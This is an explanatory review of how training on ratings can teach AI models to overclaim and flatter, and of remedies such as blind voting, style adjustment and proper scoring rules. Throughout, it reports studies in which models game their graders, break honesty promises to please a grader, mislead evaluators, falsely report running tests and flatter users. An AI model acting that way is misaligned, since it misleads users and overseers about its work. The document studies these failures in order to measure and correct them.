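Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model instead learns to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

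Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed whatever it had learned about the grader, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. In a wider set of coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on, while how they handled conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested two versions of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, one of which others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points with that training and 33 without it.

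The graders in o3's training run were automated, so this is not evidence that users' ratings teach overclaiming, but it suggests a second way that training could teach it. In the derivation, a model becomes more confident because training has reinforced confident wording. A model like the late version of o3 could overclaim because it had learned that graders reward finished work, even on a new kind of task where nobody had ever rewarded an overclaim. The same tendency could also make it more honest, as the 9% shows, but only while it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

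### What pulls the other way?

User feedback is only one part of a model's training, and other parts, such as automatic checks, may discourage overclaiming. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, calling the program excellent doesn't increase the reward.

But a zero weight doesn't penalise overclaiming either, since a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model states it confidently or with doubt. If confident answers are right more often, training on correctness alone will still make the model sound more confident, because the covariance between quality and confidence remains in the formula. Incomplete checks are also easy to exploit. The programming model that misled its evaluators was trained on an automatic reward based on the two simplest tests, and no human rated its programs during training.

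Calibration training goes further by scoring the confidence itself. A common method, the Brier score, penalises a stated confidence p by (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while claiming 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. Training a model to minimise this penalty therefore encourages it to state its real chance of being right. Leng and colleagues had some success with a related approach that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Their adjusted rewards reduced calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF and kept accuracy about the same or better.

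Under this kind of reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest guess at 60% confidence is penalized 0.24 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that behaved much like this after training on a Brier-based reward. It answered when it was at least moderately confident and otherwise withheld even an educated guess. Users would lose some correct answers as a result, as they do with other forms of underselling.

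Better raters should help too, since people in Sah and colleagues' adviser experiments marked down confident errors once they learned the truth. But the same results suggest that such raters might still teach a very accurate model to drop its hedges. Careful rating alone may not be enough. The second reward model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet wrong answers became as convincing as they did with votes from the public site.

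Some developers already have the opposite problem, excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which a judge compares individual claims with the picture. A vague claim is harder to mark as wrong, so a model could raise its score by hedging everywhere. The method therefore sets a limit on uncertain phrases, based on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each phrase over the limit, so five extra phrases cut the reward by almost 40%.

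## How does overclaiming relate to sycophancy?

Sycophancy and overclaiming can both raise a model's ratings without improving its work. Sycophancy distorts what a model says about the user or the user's views, while overclaiming distorts what it says about itself. Most of the experiments in this section varied whether an AI system agreed with people or approved of what they had done, so they are evidence about self-presentation only by analogy.

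*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a typology by Du and colleagues, in which a sycophantic model goes along with a user's false factual claim or emotional state, or accepts the user's judgement without trying to evaluate it. Because agreement can be correct, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

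### Can one reply do both?

Suppose someone asks a model to improve a café's business plan. The plan leaves out the rent, and the model's revision still isn't good enough to show investors.

| Reply | About the user's plan or views | About the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| "Your plan is brilliant. I only corrected the spelling." | Sycophantic | Accurate |
| "Your plan leaves out the rent. My version is ready for investors." | Accurate | Overclaiming |
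| "Your plan is brilliant, and my version is ready for investors." | Sycophantic | Overclaiming |
| "You're right, I shouldn't have added the rent. Sorry for my mistake." | Sycophantic | Underselling |

When a reply praises both the user's plan and the model's revision of it, the two claims are hard to separate because the revision contains most of the original. If the user gives a thumbs up, nobody can tell which claim prompted it, and a reward model may learn to favour both.

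Sycophancy and overclaiming can also conflict. A model could overclaim by criticizing the user's draft too harshly, which makes the model's revision look more valuable.

The apology in the last row resembles behavior that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported in real models. The researchers asked five AI assistants factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence in the original. Here sycophancy led assistants to undersell themselves, so a developer who measured only overclaiming would have missed it.

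### What happened with GPT-4o?

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24–25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, after concluding that the model was not behaving as intended. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI does not mention any increase in the model's claims about its own abilities or work.

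The thumbs ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also included new ways of using memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It did not report training the same model without the thumbs data, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

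OpenAI also said that the model's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found evidence of a broad effect in other models. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the company's release tests measured it. The standard tests and the user trial looked good, and OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later said that releasing the update was "the wrong call".

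OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

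### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma and colleagues were among the first to look for a preference for agreement in training data. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

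In another experiment, crowdworkers saw a common misconception and two answers to it. One agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up and had not stated the misconception themselves, so those who chose the false answer probably found it convincing rather than enjoyed being told they were right.

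The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, although for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for sycophancy was therefore a preference for answers with more content, which also complicates the research on answers that express doubt.

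Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the question again with a larger sample and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

| Dataset | Agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public comparison site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
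| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference reflects good judgement, because users are often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, people chose the answer that agreed more about 14 percentage points more often than the one that agreed less, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

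The results for false claims about moral or personal matters varied much more. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Developers who train on votes from Chatbot Arena visitors may therefore be rewarding agreement where it does the most harm, and training can turn even a 59% preference into a strong tendency. However, the answers differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of agreement.

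### How much does approval raise ratings?

Experiments can isolate the effect of approval better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Two of the experiments first appeared in a 2025 version of the paper. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

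The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a critical one. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
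| Trust in the adviser's capability and reliability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

Participants rated the quality of approving replies about 9 to 15% higher. These replies also made the AI seem more capable, although it had made no claim about its ability. Sycophancy can therefore raise users' opinion of an AI's ability, which is also the aim of overclaiming. Participants who talked to the approving AI often called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as those who talked to the critical one.

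The comparison probably exaggerates how much people reward approval, because the alternative was criticism. In the real conflicts, according to the 2025 version, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some users had presumably behaved well, so they had good reason to rate the critical chatbot poorly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a supportive AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user. The AIs all had the same instructions on tone and format. This design could separate a reward for approval from a penalty for criticism.

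In *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026) varied whether a system agreed with the participant independently of how the choice turned out. The 101 participants made 40 everyday choices with what they believed were four AI decision-support systems. For example, a participant chose between breathable and waterproof shoes for a day in Rome. The system then stated its own choice, and the participant learned which choice took effect and how the day went.

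Participants' satisfaction with the outcome averaged 79.6 out of 100 when the outcome was good and 37.1 when it was bad. Satisfaction averaged 68.6 when the system had agreed with the participant and 48.1 when it had disagreed. Agreement raised satisfaction by about the same amount after good and bad outcomes.

However, in every disagreement the researchers analysed, the system's choice overrode the participant's. People may have disliked being overruled more than the disagreement itself. A chatbot usually leaves the decision to the user, so disagreeing may lower its rating by less than 20 points.

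### How often do models praise too much?

Praise is different from agreement, since a model can call an argument brilliant and still reject its conclusion. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise by comparing how much a model gave with how much the situation warranted, based on the quality of the person's contribution and what one would expect from that person. For example, a five-year-old who solves an easy sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same.

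By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The threshold is partly a matter of opinion. Two teachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, agreed only moderately on which responses contained too much praise.

Excessive praise varied much more by topic than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry, where the questions had correct answers. It also found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Adding "What do you think?" to a message made excessive praise more common in all four models, raising GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%.

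Most of the praise was for what the user had produced, and much less was for the user's character or effort. Praise for the user's work overlaps most with overclaiming, because a model that helped write a letter is also praising its own work when it calls the letter excellent.

The praise also carried little information, almost as little as the word "certainly" from a model that writes it in every answer. The warranted amount of praise rose almost 200-fold between the situations that deserved the least and the most, but the amount GPT-5.4 gave rose only about fourfold. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure users' reactions, so their results don't show whether excessive praise earns higher ratings.

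### Could flattery work through the user's self-confidence?

In the landing-page experiment, people who became more confident about doing the tasks with the model also tended to raise their ratings of it. Morabito and colleagues report that this increase in confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of people's work (0.21), although their noisy quality scores would have weakened any correlation. People could apparently come to feel more capable without doing much better, so flattery might raise a model's ratings by giving users that feeling.

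This is an inference, because the experiment did not vary flattery. Even the link between users' confidence and their ratings may not be causal. A pleasant session could have raised both, or liking the model could have made people more confident. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval from the model raised both the ratings and people's belief that they were in the right, which fits the inference. But feeling justified in a quarrel is different from feeling able to write a good letter, and something other than that belief may have raised the ratings.

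Praise may also raise ratings simply because people like receiving it. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research by Fogg and Nass (1997) and Chai and colleagues (2026) in which praise from computers affected people's feelings and evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. Someone who knows that praise is empty has little reason to feel more capable, but may still enjoy it and rate its source more highly.

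Researchers could test this idea by having people improve a letter with a model that gives everyone the same suggestions. They would randomize whether the model praises the user's contribution and, separately, whether it praises its own. They would then measure the user's self-confidence before asking for a rating. If the idea is right, praise for the user should raise self-confidence, and the people whose confidence rises most should account for most of the increase in ratings.

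That would still not prove that users' self-confidence causes the higher ratings. The researchers would also need to raise some users' self-confidence without flattery from the model, for example by having a human judge give good marks to users chosen at random. If those users also rated the model higher, self-confidence would be a plausible cause.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If praise raised confidence by half a standard deviation, and the 0.47 association between confidence and usefulness ratings were entirely causal, ratings would rise by about 0.24 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take about 280 people with praise and 280 without.

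The manipulation would also have to change only one behavior at a time. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes user studies of opinion discussions and writing help with four AI personas, including an objective one and a strongly sycophantic one. The sycophantic persona supports the user's position and backs down when the user objects, so these two personas differ in their advice as well as in how much they flatter.

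### Where does the comparison break down?

A model's false claim about its own work can be easier to detect than undeserved praise for the user's. If a model says that all tests pass, the user can run them. If it says that a café plan is brilliant, the user may need a year to find out, and if the café fails, the cause could be the weather, a new competitor or the user's own management. The user also bears at least some of the blame for a failed plan because they made it, whereas a false claim about the tests reflects badly on the model.

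Flattery can also make people less likely to look for evidence against it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received approving replies were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and someone who never apologises may not find out how that person would have responded.

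Whether a user can check a claim may matter more than whether it is about the user or the model. Some overclaims are hard to check, such as a model's claim that a letter it wrote is excellent, and some flattery is easy to check, such as praise for a wrong sum. Excessive praise was rare in economics and chemistry, and customer-service agents made few false claims in the one setting where customers could check the outcome.

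People can also recognise flattery without checking whether any particular compliment is true. OpenAI took a few days to conclude that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, although users in its earlier trial had seemed to like the model. A company that sees many conversations can notice that the model approves of almost everything, while each user sees only a few compliments, which could all be deserved.

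These differences affect how well later ratings would work. In the experiment with shopping assistants, collecting ratings after buyers knew the outcome removed most of the reward for false claims. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should likewise help with overclaims that users eventually discover. It may help less with flattery, because a user who still believes the compliment a month later will be satisfied.

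Sycophancy may cause a different kind of disappointment. In Musicò and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction after a disagreement was 3.75 points lower when the system usually agreed, apparently because people had come to expect agreement, much as a promise leads them to expect good work. The effect was small, but the systems differed only modestly. The agreeable ones sided with the participant in six cases out of ten, and the others in four. Satisfaction might fall further when a model that has approved of everything a user wrote for months points out a flaw in their plan.

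## How can ratings be corrected for expectations and confidence?

No single remedy covers all four points at which a model's own words can affect its ratings. Most evidence on remedies concerns reputation, company announcements or writing style, and little of it concerns what models say about themselves.

| Remedy | What it can block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the model's name | Reputation, but none of the four | Impractical in a product people already know |
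| Recording expectations before use | Self-descriptions and promises | An extra question, which may itself affect ratings |
| Removing self-assessments before rating | Self-descriptions, promises and reports of success | Useful warnings disappear too |
| Rating after checking the work | All four, as far as the user can check | Fewer and slower ratings |
| Adjusting scores for style | Confident wording, if someone measures it | Justified confidence loses credit |
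| Rewarding calibration in training | Confident wording and checkable reports | Someone has to know the right answers |

### Hiding the model's name

Morabito and colleagues argue that any evaluation based on users' judgements should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. Chatbot Arena hides it, so visitors vote between two unnamed models. Arena, the company that runs the site, also discards conversations in which a visitor tried to identify a model, for example by asking "What is your name?" According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025.

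Blind voting removes the model's reputation, but a model can still write "I am good at contract law" or "this draft will be excellent" without giving its name. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allows developers to choose a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, and to test several unreleased versions anonymously. If voters favour a confident tone, blind voting could help a developer find the version that uses it most effectively.

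Blinding also fails when people recognise a model from its answers, as Morabito and colleagues point out. Arena's filter looks for questions about identity, so it would miss a visitor who recognises a model's style. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. A model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Visitors may have recognised the style or preferred an answer that matched the rest of the conversation. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

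Developers cannot collect blind ratings within a product such as ChatGPT, because its users know what they are using. Blinding also hides a model's reputation, which, when deserved, helps users decide how far to trust an answer they cannot check.

### Measuring expectations

A developer that cannot hide the model's name can ask users how good they expect a letter to be, on the same scale as the later rating. Answers given before the model has written anything reflect reputation and marketing. If the developer asks again after the model makes a promise but before it writes the draft, the change in the answers shows how much the promise raised expectations. This method misses the effects of confident wording and reports of success, because those arrive with the work or after it.

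It is tempting to subtract the expectation from the experience and use the gap to explain satisfaction. Brown, Venkatesh and colleagues (2008), in *Expectation confirmation*, explain that this assumes the two have equal and opposite effects. Suppose satisfaction depends only on experience, P, and expectation, E, has no effect. If P and E both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, a regression of satisfaction on the gap gives a slope of

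Cov(P, P − E) / Var(P − E) = (1 − r) / (2 − 2r) = 1/2

The analysis would imply that each extra point of expectation lowers satisfaction by half a point, although its real effect is zero.

Polynomial regression avoids this by keeping the two measures separate:

Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Z is satisfaction, X is experience and Y is expectation, with X and Y measured from the midpoint of their scale. The regression finds the coefficients that best fit the data, and each theory predicts a different pattern of coefficients.

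| Theory | Predicted coefficients |
|---|---|
| Only experience matters | b₁ positive, the others zero |
| Shortfalls disappoint and surpluses please | b₁ positive, b₂ negative and equally large, the others zero |
| Any wrong expectation lowers satisfaction | b₃ and b₅ negative and equal, b₄ positive and twice as large, b₁ and b₂ zero |

Subtraction allows only the second pattern. The full equation can also detect simple assimilation, which would make b₂ positive.

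Researchers often plot the result as a response surface, a landscape in which experience and expectation are the two directions on the ground and satisfaction is the height. They then look at two paths across it. Along the path where people get what they expected (Y = X), the height changes by

(b₁ + b₂)X + (b₃ + b₄ + b₅)X²

This shows whether people who expect a lot and get it are happier than people who expect little and get it. Along the path from the worst disappointment to the best surprise (Y = −X), the height changes by

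(b₁ − b₂)X + (b₃ − b₄ + b₅)X²

If satisfaction peaks in the middle of this path, surprises of either kind lower it. Assimilation-contrast theory also requires cubic terms, because it predicts that satisfaction falls, rises and falls again as expectations increase.

Brown and colleagues applied the method to 648 bank employees whose employer was introducing a new computer system. The employees reported their expectations after training and their experiences four to six months after the system arrived. Company announcements and training had shaped their expectations, so the study is evidence about expectations based on what others say about a system.

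For ease of use, an extra point of experience was associated with 0.48 more points of satisfaction, and an extra point of expectation with 0.08 more, which was not significant at the usual level. For usefulness, the figures were 0.43 and −0.01, and b₄ was 0.04. Each extra point of expectation therefore raised satisfaction by about 0.07 when the system's usefulness was two points above the midpoint, and lowered it by about 0.09 when usefulness was two points below. These coefficients imply that high expectations make a bad experience less satisfying, contrary to Brown and colleagues' suggestion that they cushion it. Cubic terms did not significantly improve the fit, and the data were clearly inconsistent with the equal and opposite effects that subtraction assumes.

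A developer could use such an equation to estimate how each user would have rated the work with an average expectation. If b₂ were 0.1 and the other expectation terms were zero, the correction would subtract 0.2 from the rating of a user who expected a 9 when the average expectation was 7. For this correction, X should be an independent measure of quality, such as an expert's score, because a user's own impression of the work may already have moved towards the expectation, and the developer would be counting that shift as experience.

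Adjusting for expectations can be unfair to good models if quality is poorly measured. People have good reason to expect more of these models, so their expectations partly reflect quality, and removing the effect of expectations also removes some of the effect of quality. Asking users what they expect may also make them more likely to notice a shortfall, as it probably did in Kopalle and Lehmann's tyre survey. A developer can test for this by asking a random half of users about their expectations and comparing the two halves' ratings.

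### How would an experiment isolate self-presentation?

Researchers could run an experiment to measure how many points a model gains by praising itself, which neither blinding nor a question about expectations shows. They would collect cover letters and contract summaries, have experts score them, and keep equal numbers of good and poor ones. They would then randomly add a self-description, a promise, a report of success or nothing to each, and otherwise keep its text the same for everyone who rated it. Participants would rate it immediately and again after seeing the expert's assessment.

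To vary confident wording, researchers would have to rewrite the answers. They could use a method from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, then rewrote the new version to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions, not the original, so accidental effects of rewriting were more likely to be present in both. Researchers would still have to check that the facts had stayed the same. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to sound unsure introduced an error in physics.

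Researchers would also need to confirm that the tone had changed. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model to score how assertive a text is from 0 to 1, and compares the model's scores with human ratings. The instructions give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so researchers would have to handle refusals separately.

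If a flattering claim raised ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, detecting that effect reliably would take about 390 people who saw the claim and 390 who did not, with each person rating one piece of work. Testing whether the effect was 0.2 standard deviations larger for contract summaries than for letters would take about four times as many people in total.

The experiment would mislead some participants about poor work, so researchers should tell them afterwards and avoid using documents that people intend to rely on. A company could run a safer version in its product by randomly leaving out its model's self-praise.

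### Collecting ratings after people have checked

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, collecting ratings later removed most of the reward for false claims. But in ordinary use, many people would not come back to give a later rating, and those who did might be unusually pleased or annoyed. Later ratings also depend on events the model did not control, such as whether an employer was hiring.

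A developer can correct a model's average rating by checking a random sample of the ratings. Suppose 10,000 immediate ratings average 4.2 stars. The developer picks 200 of them at random, has experts check the model's work, shows the users what the experts found, and asks them to rate it again. If those users' average falls from 4.3 to 3.8, immediate ratings are about 0.5 too high, and the corrected average for all 10,000 is 3.7. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one star, the estimated correction has a standard error of about 0.07. The method works for any number of ratings as long as the sample is random and nearly everyone in it responds, but it cannot identify which unchecked ratings are wrong.

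Expert checks are expensive, and a confident report can also influence experts if they read it first. AI judges are cheaper but may add their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges preferred the more sycophantic of two versions about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

Removing a model's self-assessment before people rate its work keeps promises, self-descriptions and reports of success from influencing the ratings. But it also removes statements users need, such as "I read 40 of the 60 files". A better procedure is to have people rate the work without seeing the model's message, then read the message and rate its accuracy separately.

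The reward model's input must also exclude the self-assessment, or the reward model may learn to reward "all tests pass" just because the phrase usually accompanies good work. When the self-assessment is hidden from both the raters and the reward model, the rating of the work gives the AI model no incentive to report honestly, so the separate accuracy score has to provide one. Advani found that hiding the self-assessment is not enough to make AI judges reliable.

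Measures of user behaviour can replace some ratings. In June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking of agents that uses signals such as file downloads, signs of disapproval and repeated attempts. These signals can also be misleading. One score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. In September Arena changed the score to give credit for getting things right first time. It could still disadvantage honest agents, because an agent that admits a gap in its work may receive more corrections than one that hides it.

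### How do public leaderboards adjust for style?

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γz

Here a and b are the models' scores, z is the difference in style and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum. An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. Li and colleagues also adjusted for headers, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

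Arena later added emojis and five categories of emotional tone. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Tone is part of the model's own wording, but it differs from confidence, since a model can express doubt cheerfully.

Neither set of adjustments includes expressed confidence, although there is evidence that it matters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined which traits Chatbot Arena votes encourage. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, almost the same as being more factually correct (0.11). Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. More structured formatting scored highest, at 0.17. These scores are associations, and confident answers may also have been longer or better.

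Arena could adjust for confidence the same way it adjusts for length, using an assertiveness score like the one described above. Suppose γ for confidence were 0.5 and two equally good models gave answers with assertiveness scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The log-odds of the more assertive answer winning would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would win about 57% of the time. With the adjustment, that advantage would be counted as an effect of tone, and the models' scores would be equal.

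But the votes are observational, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis. If answers that sound confident are more often right, γ will include some of the effect of being right, and the adjustment will lower the rating of a model that is both accurate and appropriately confident. Including a measure of accuracy in the same formula would reduce this problem. The effect of style can also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search models by default because style seemed to affect those votes differently. Scale AI's leaderboard adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. That seems sensible given how much votes on compar:IA depended on how quickly answers appeared.

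In July 2026 Arena introduced a more direct check for false statements. It takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the claims it can verify online, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins on factuality. An answer with no verifiable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. Users can choose a ranking that weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%.

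Arena has labelled more than two million claims this way, and about 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Voters' preferences were only weakly related to factuality. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased.

The published factuality score averages the truth of a model's claims and does not account for how confidently the model made them, so flagging a claim as doubtful may not raise the score. It also leaves out claims about the model's own work. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model claiming to have run all the tests when it ran none, and classes this as a hallucination that the score does not cover.

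The Alignment Index, a separate ranking introduced in October 2026, addresses false reports of success. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it measures "deceptive completion" in real agent sessions, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution. Since July, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If users vote for confident answers, those rankings will probably favour models that give them.

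### Can developers retrain the reward model?

A leaderboard can adjust its scores after people vote, but training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers with the rewriting method described above, and three people judged each pair. Overall, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. The researchers call this miscalibration, but the term here doesn't refer to whether confidence matches accuracy.

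The reward models seem to have exaggerated patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

To correct this, the researchers took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They rewrote the rejected answer to add it, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. They used at most 1,000 examples per feature. Average disagreement between models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in how often they preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

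| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clearly larger than chance would produce. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because judging them required specialist knowledge, so the largest improvement depends on ratings from people who knew the purpose of the study.

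Expressed confidence was not one of the five features, but developers could treat it the same way, though they should probably change the method first. The new examples add the feature only to the rejected answer, which teaches the reward model to penalise it. That may be acceptable for needless jargon, but a reward model trained this way on confidence would penalise it even when the answer is right, and the resulting model might undersell its work. Adding confident wording equally often to better and worse answers would instead teach the reward model to ignore tone.

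Even a reward model that ignores tone has a drawback, because it does not reward a well-calibrated model for wording that helps users judge which answers to trust.

### Why does a proper scoring rule reward honesty?

Calibration-aware rewards, such as those based on the Brier score, keep confidence as a signal and score its accuracy. If a model states a confidence of p and its real chance of being right is q, its average Brier penalty is

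q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Once the model has chosen its answer, the last term is fixed. The first term is zero only if the stated confidence equals the real chance. A rule like this, which gives the best score on average for stating the real chance, is called a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. A simpler example is the distance between the stated confidence, p, and the result, which is 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. The table compares the two penalties for a model that has a 70% chance of being right.

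| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A developer who used the distance penalty to discourage overconfidence would encourage it instead, because that penalty is lowest when the model claims certainty. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is lowest when the model states its confidence honestly.

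A model can avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, because q(1 − q) is zero when q is zero. Adding one point for each correct answer removes that advantage. A model that states its true confidence then scores q − q(1 − q) = q² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right score higher. But a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, so the model has little incentive to offer it.

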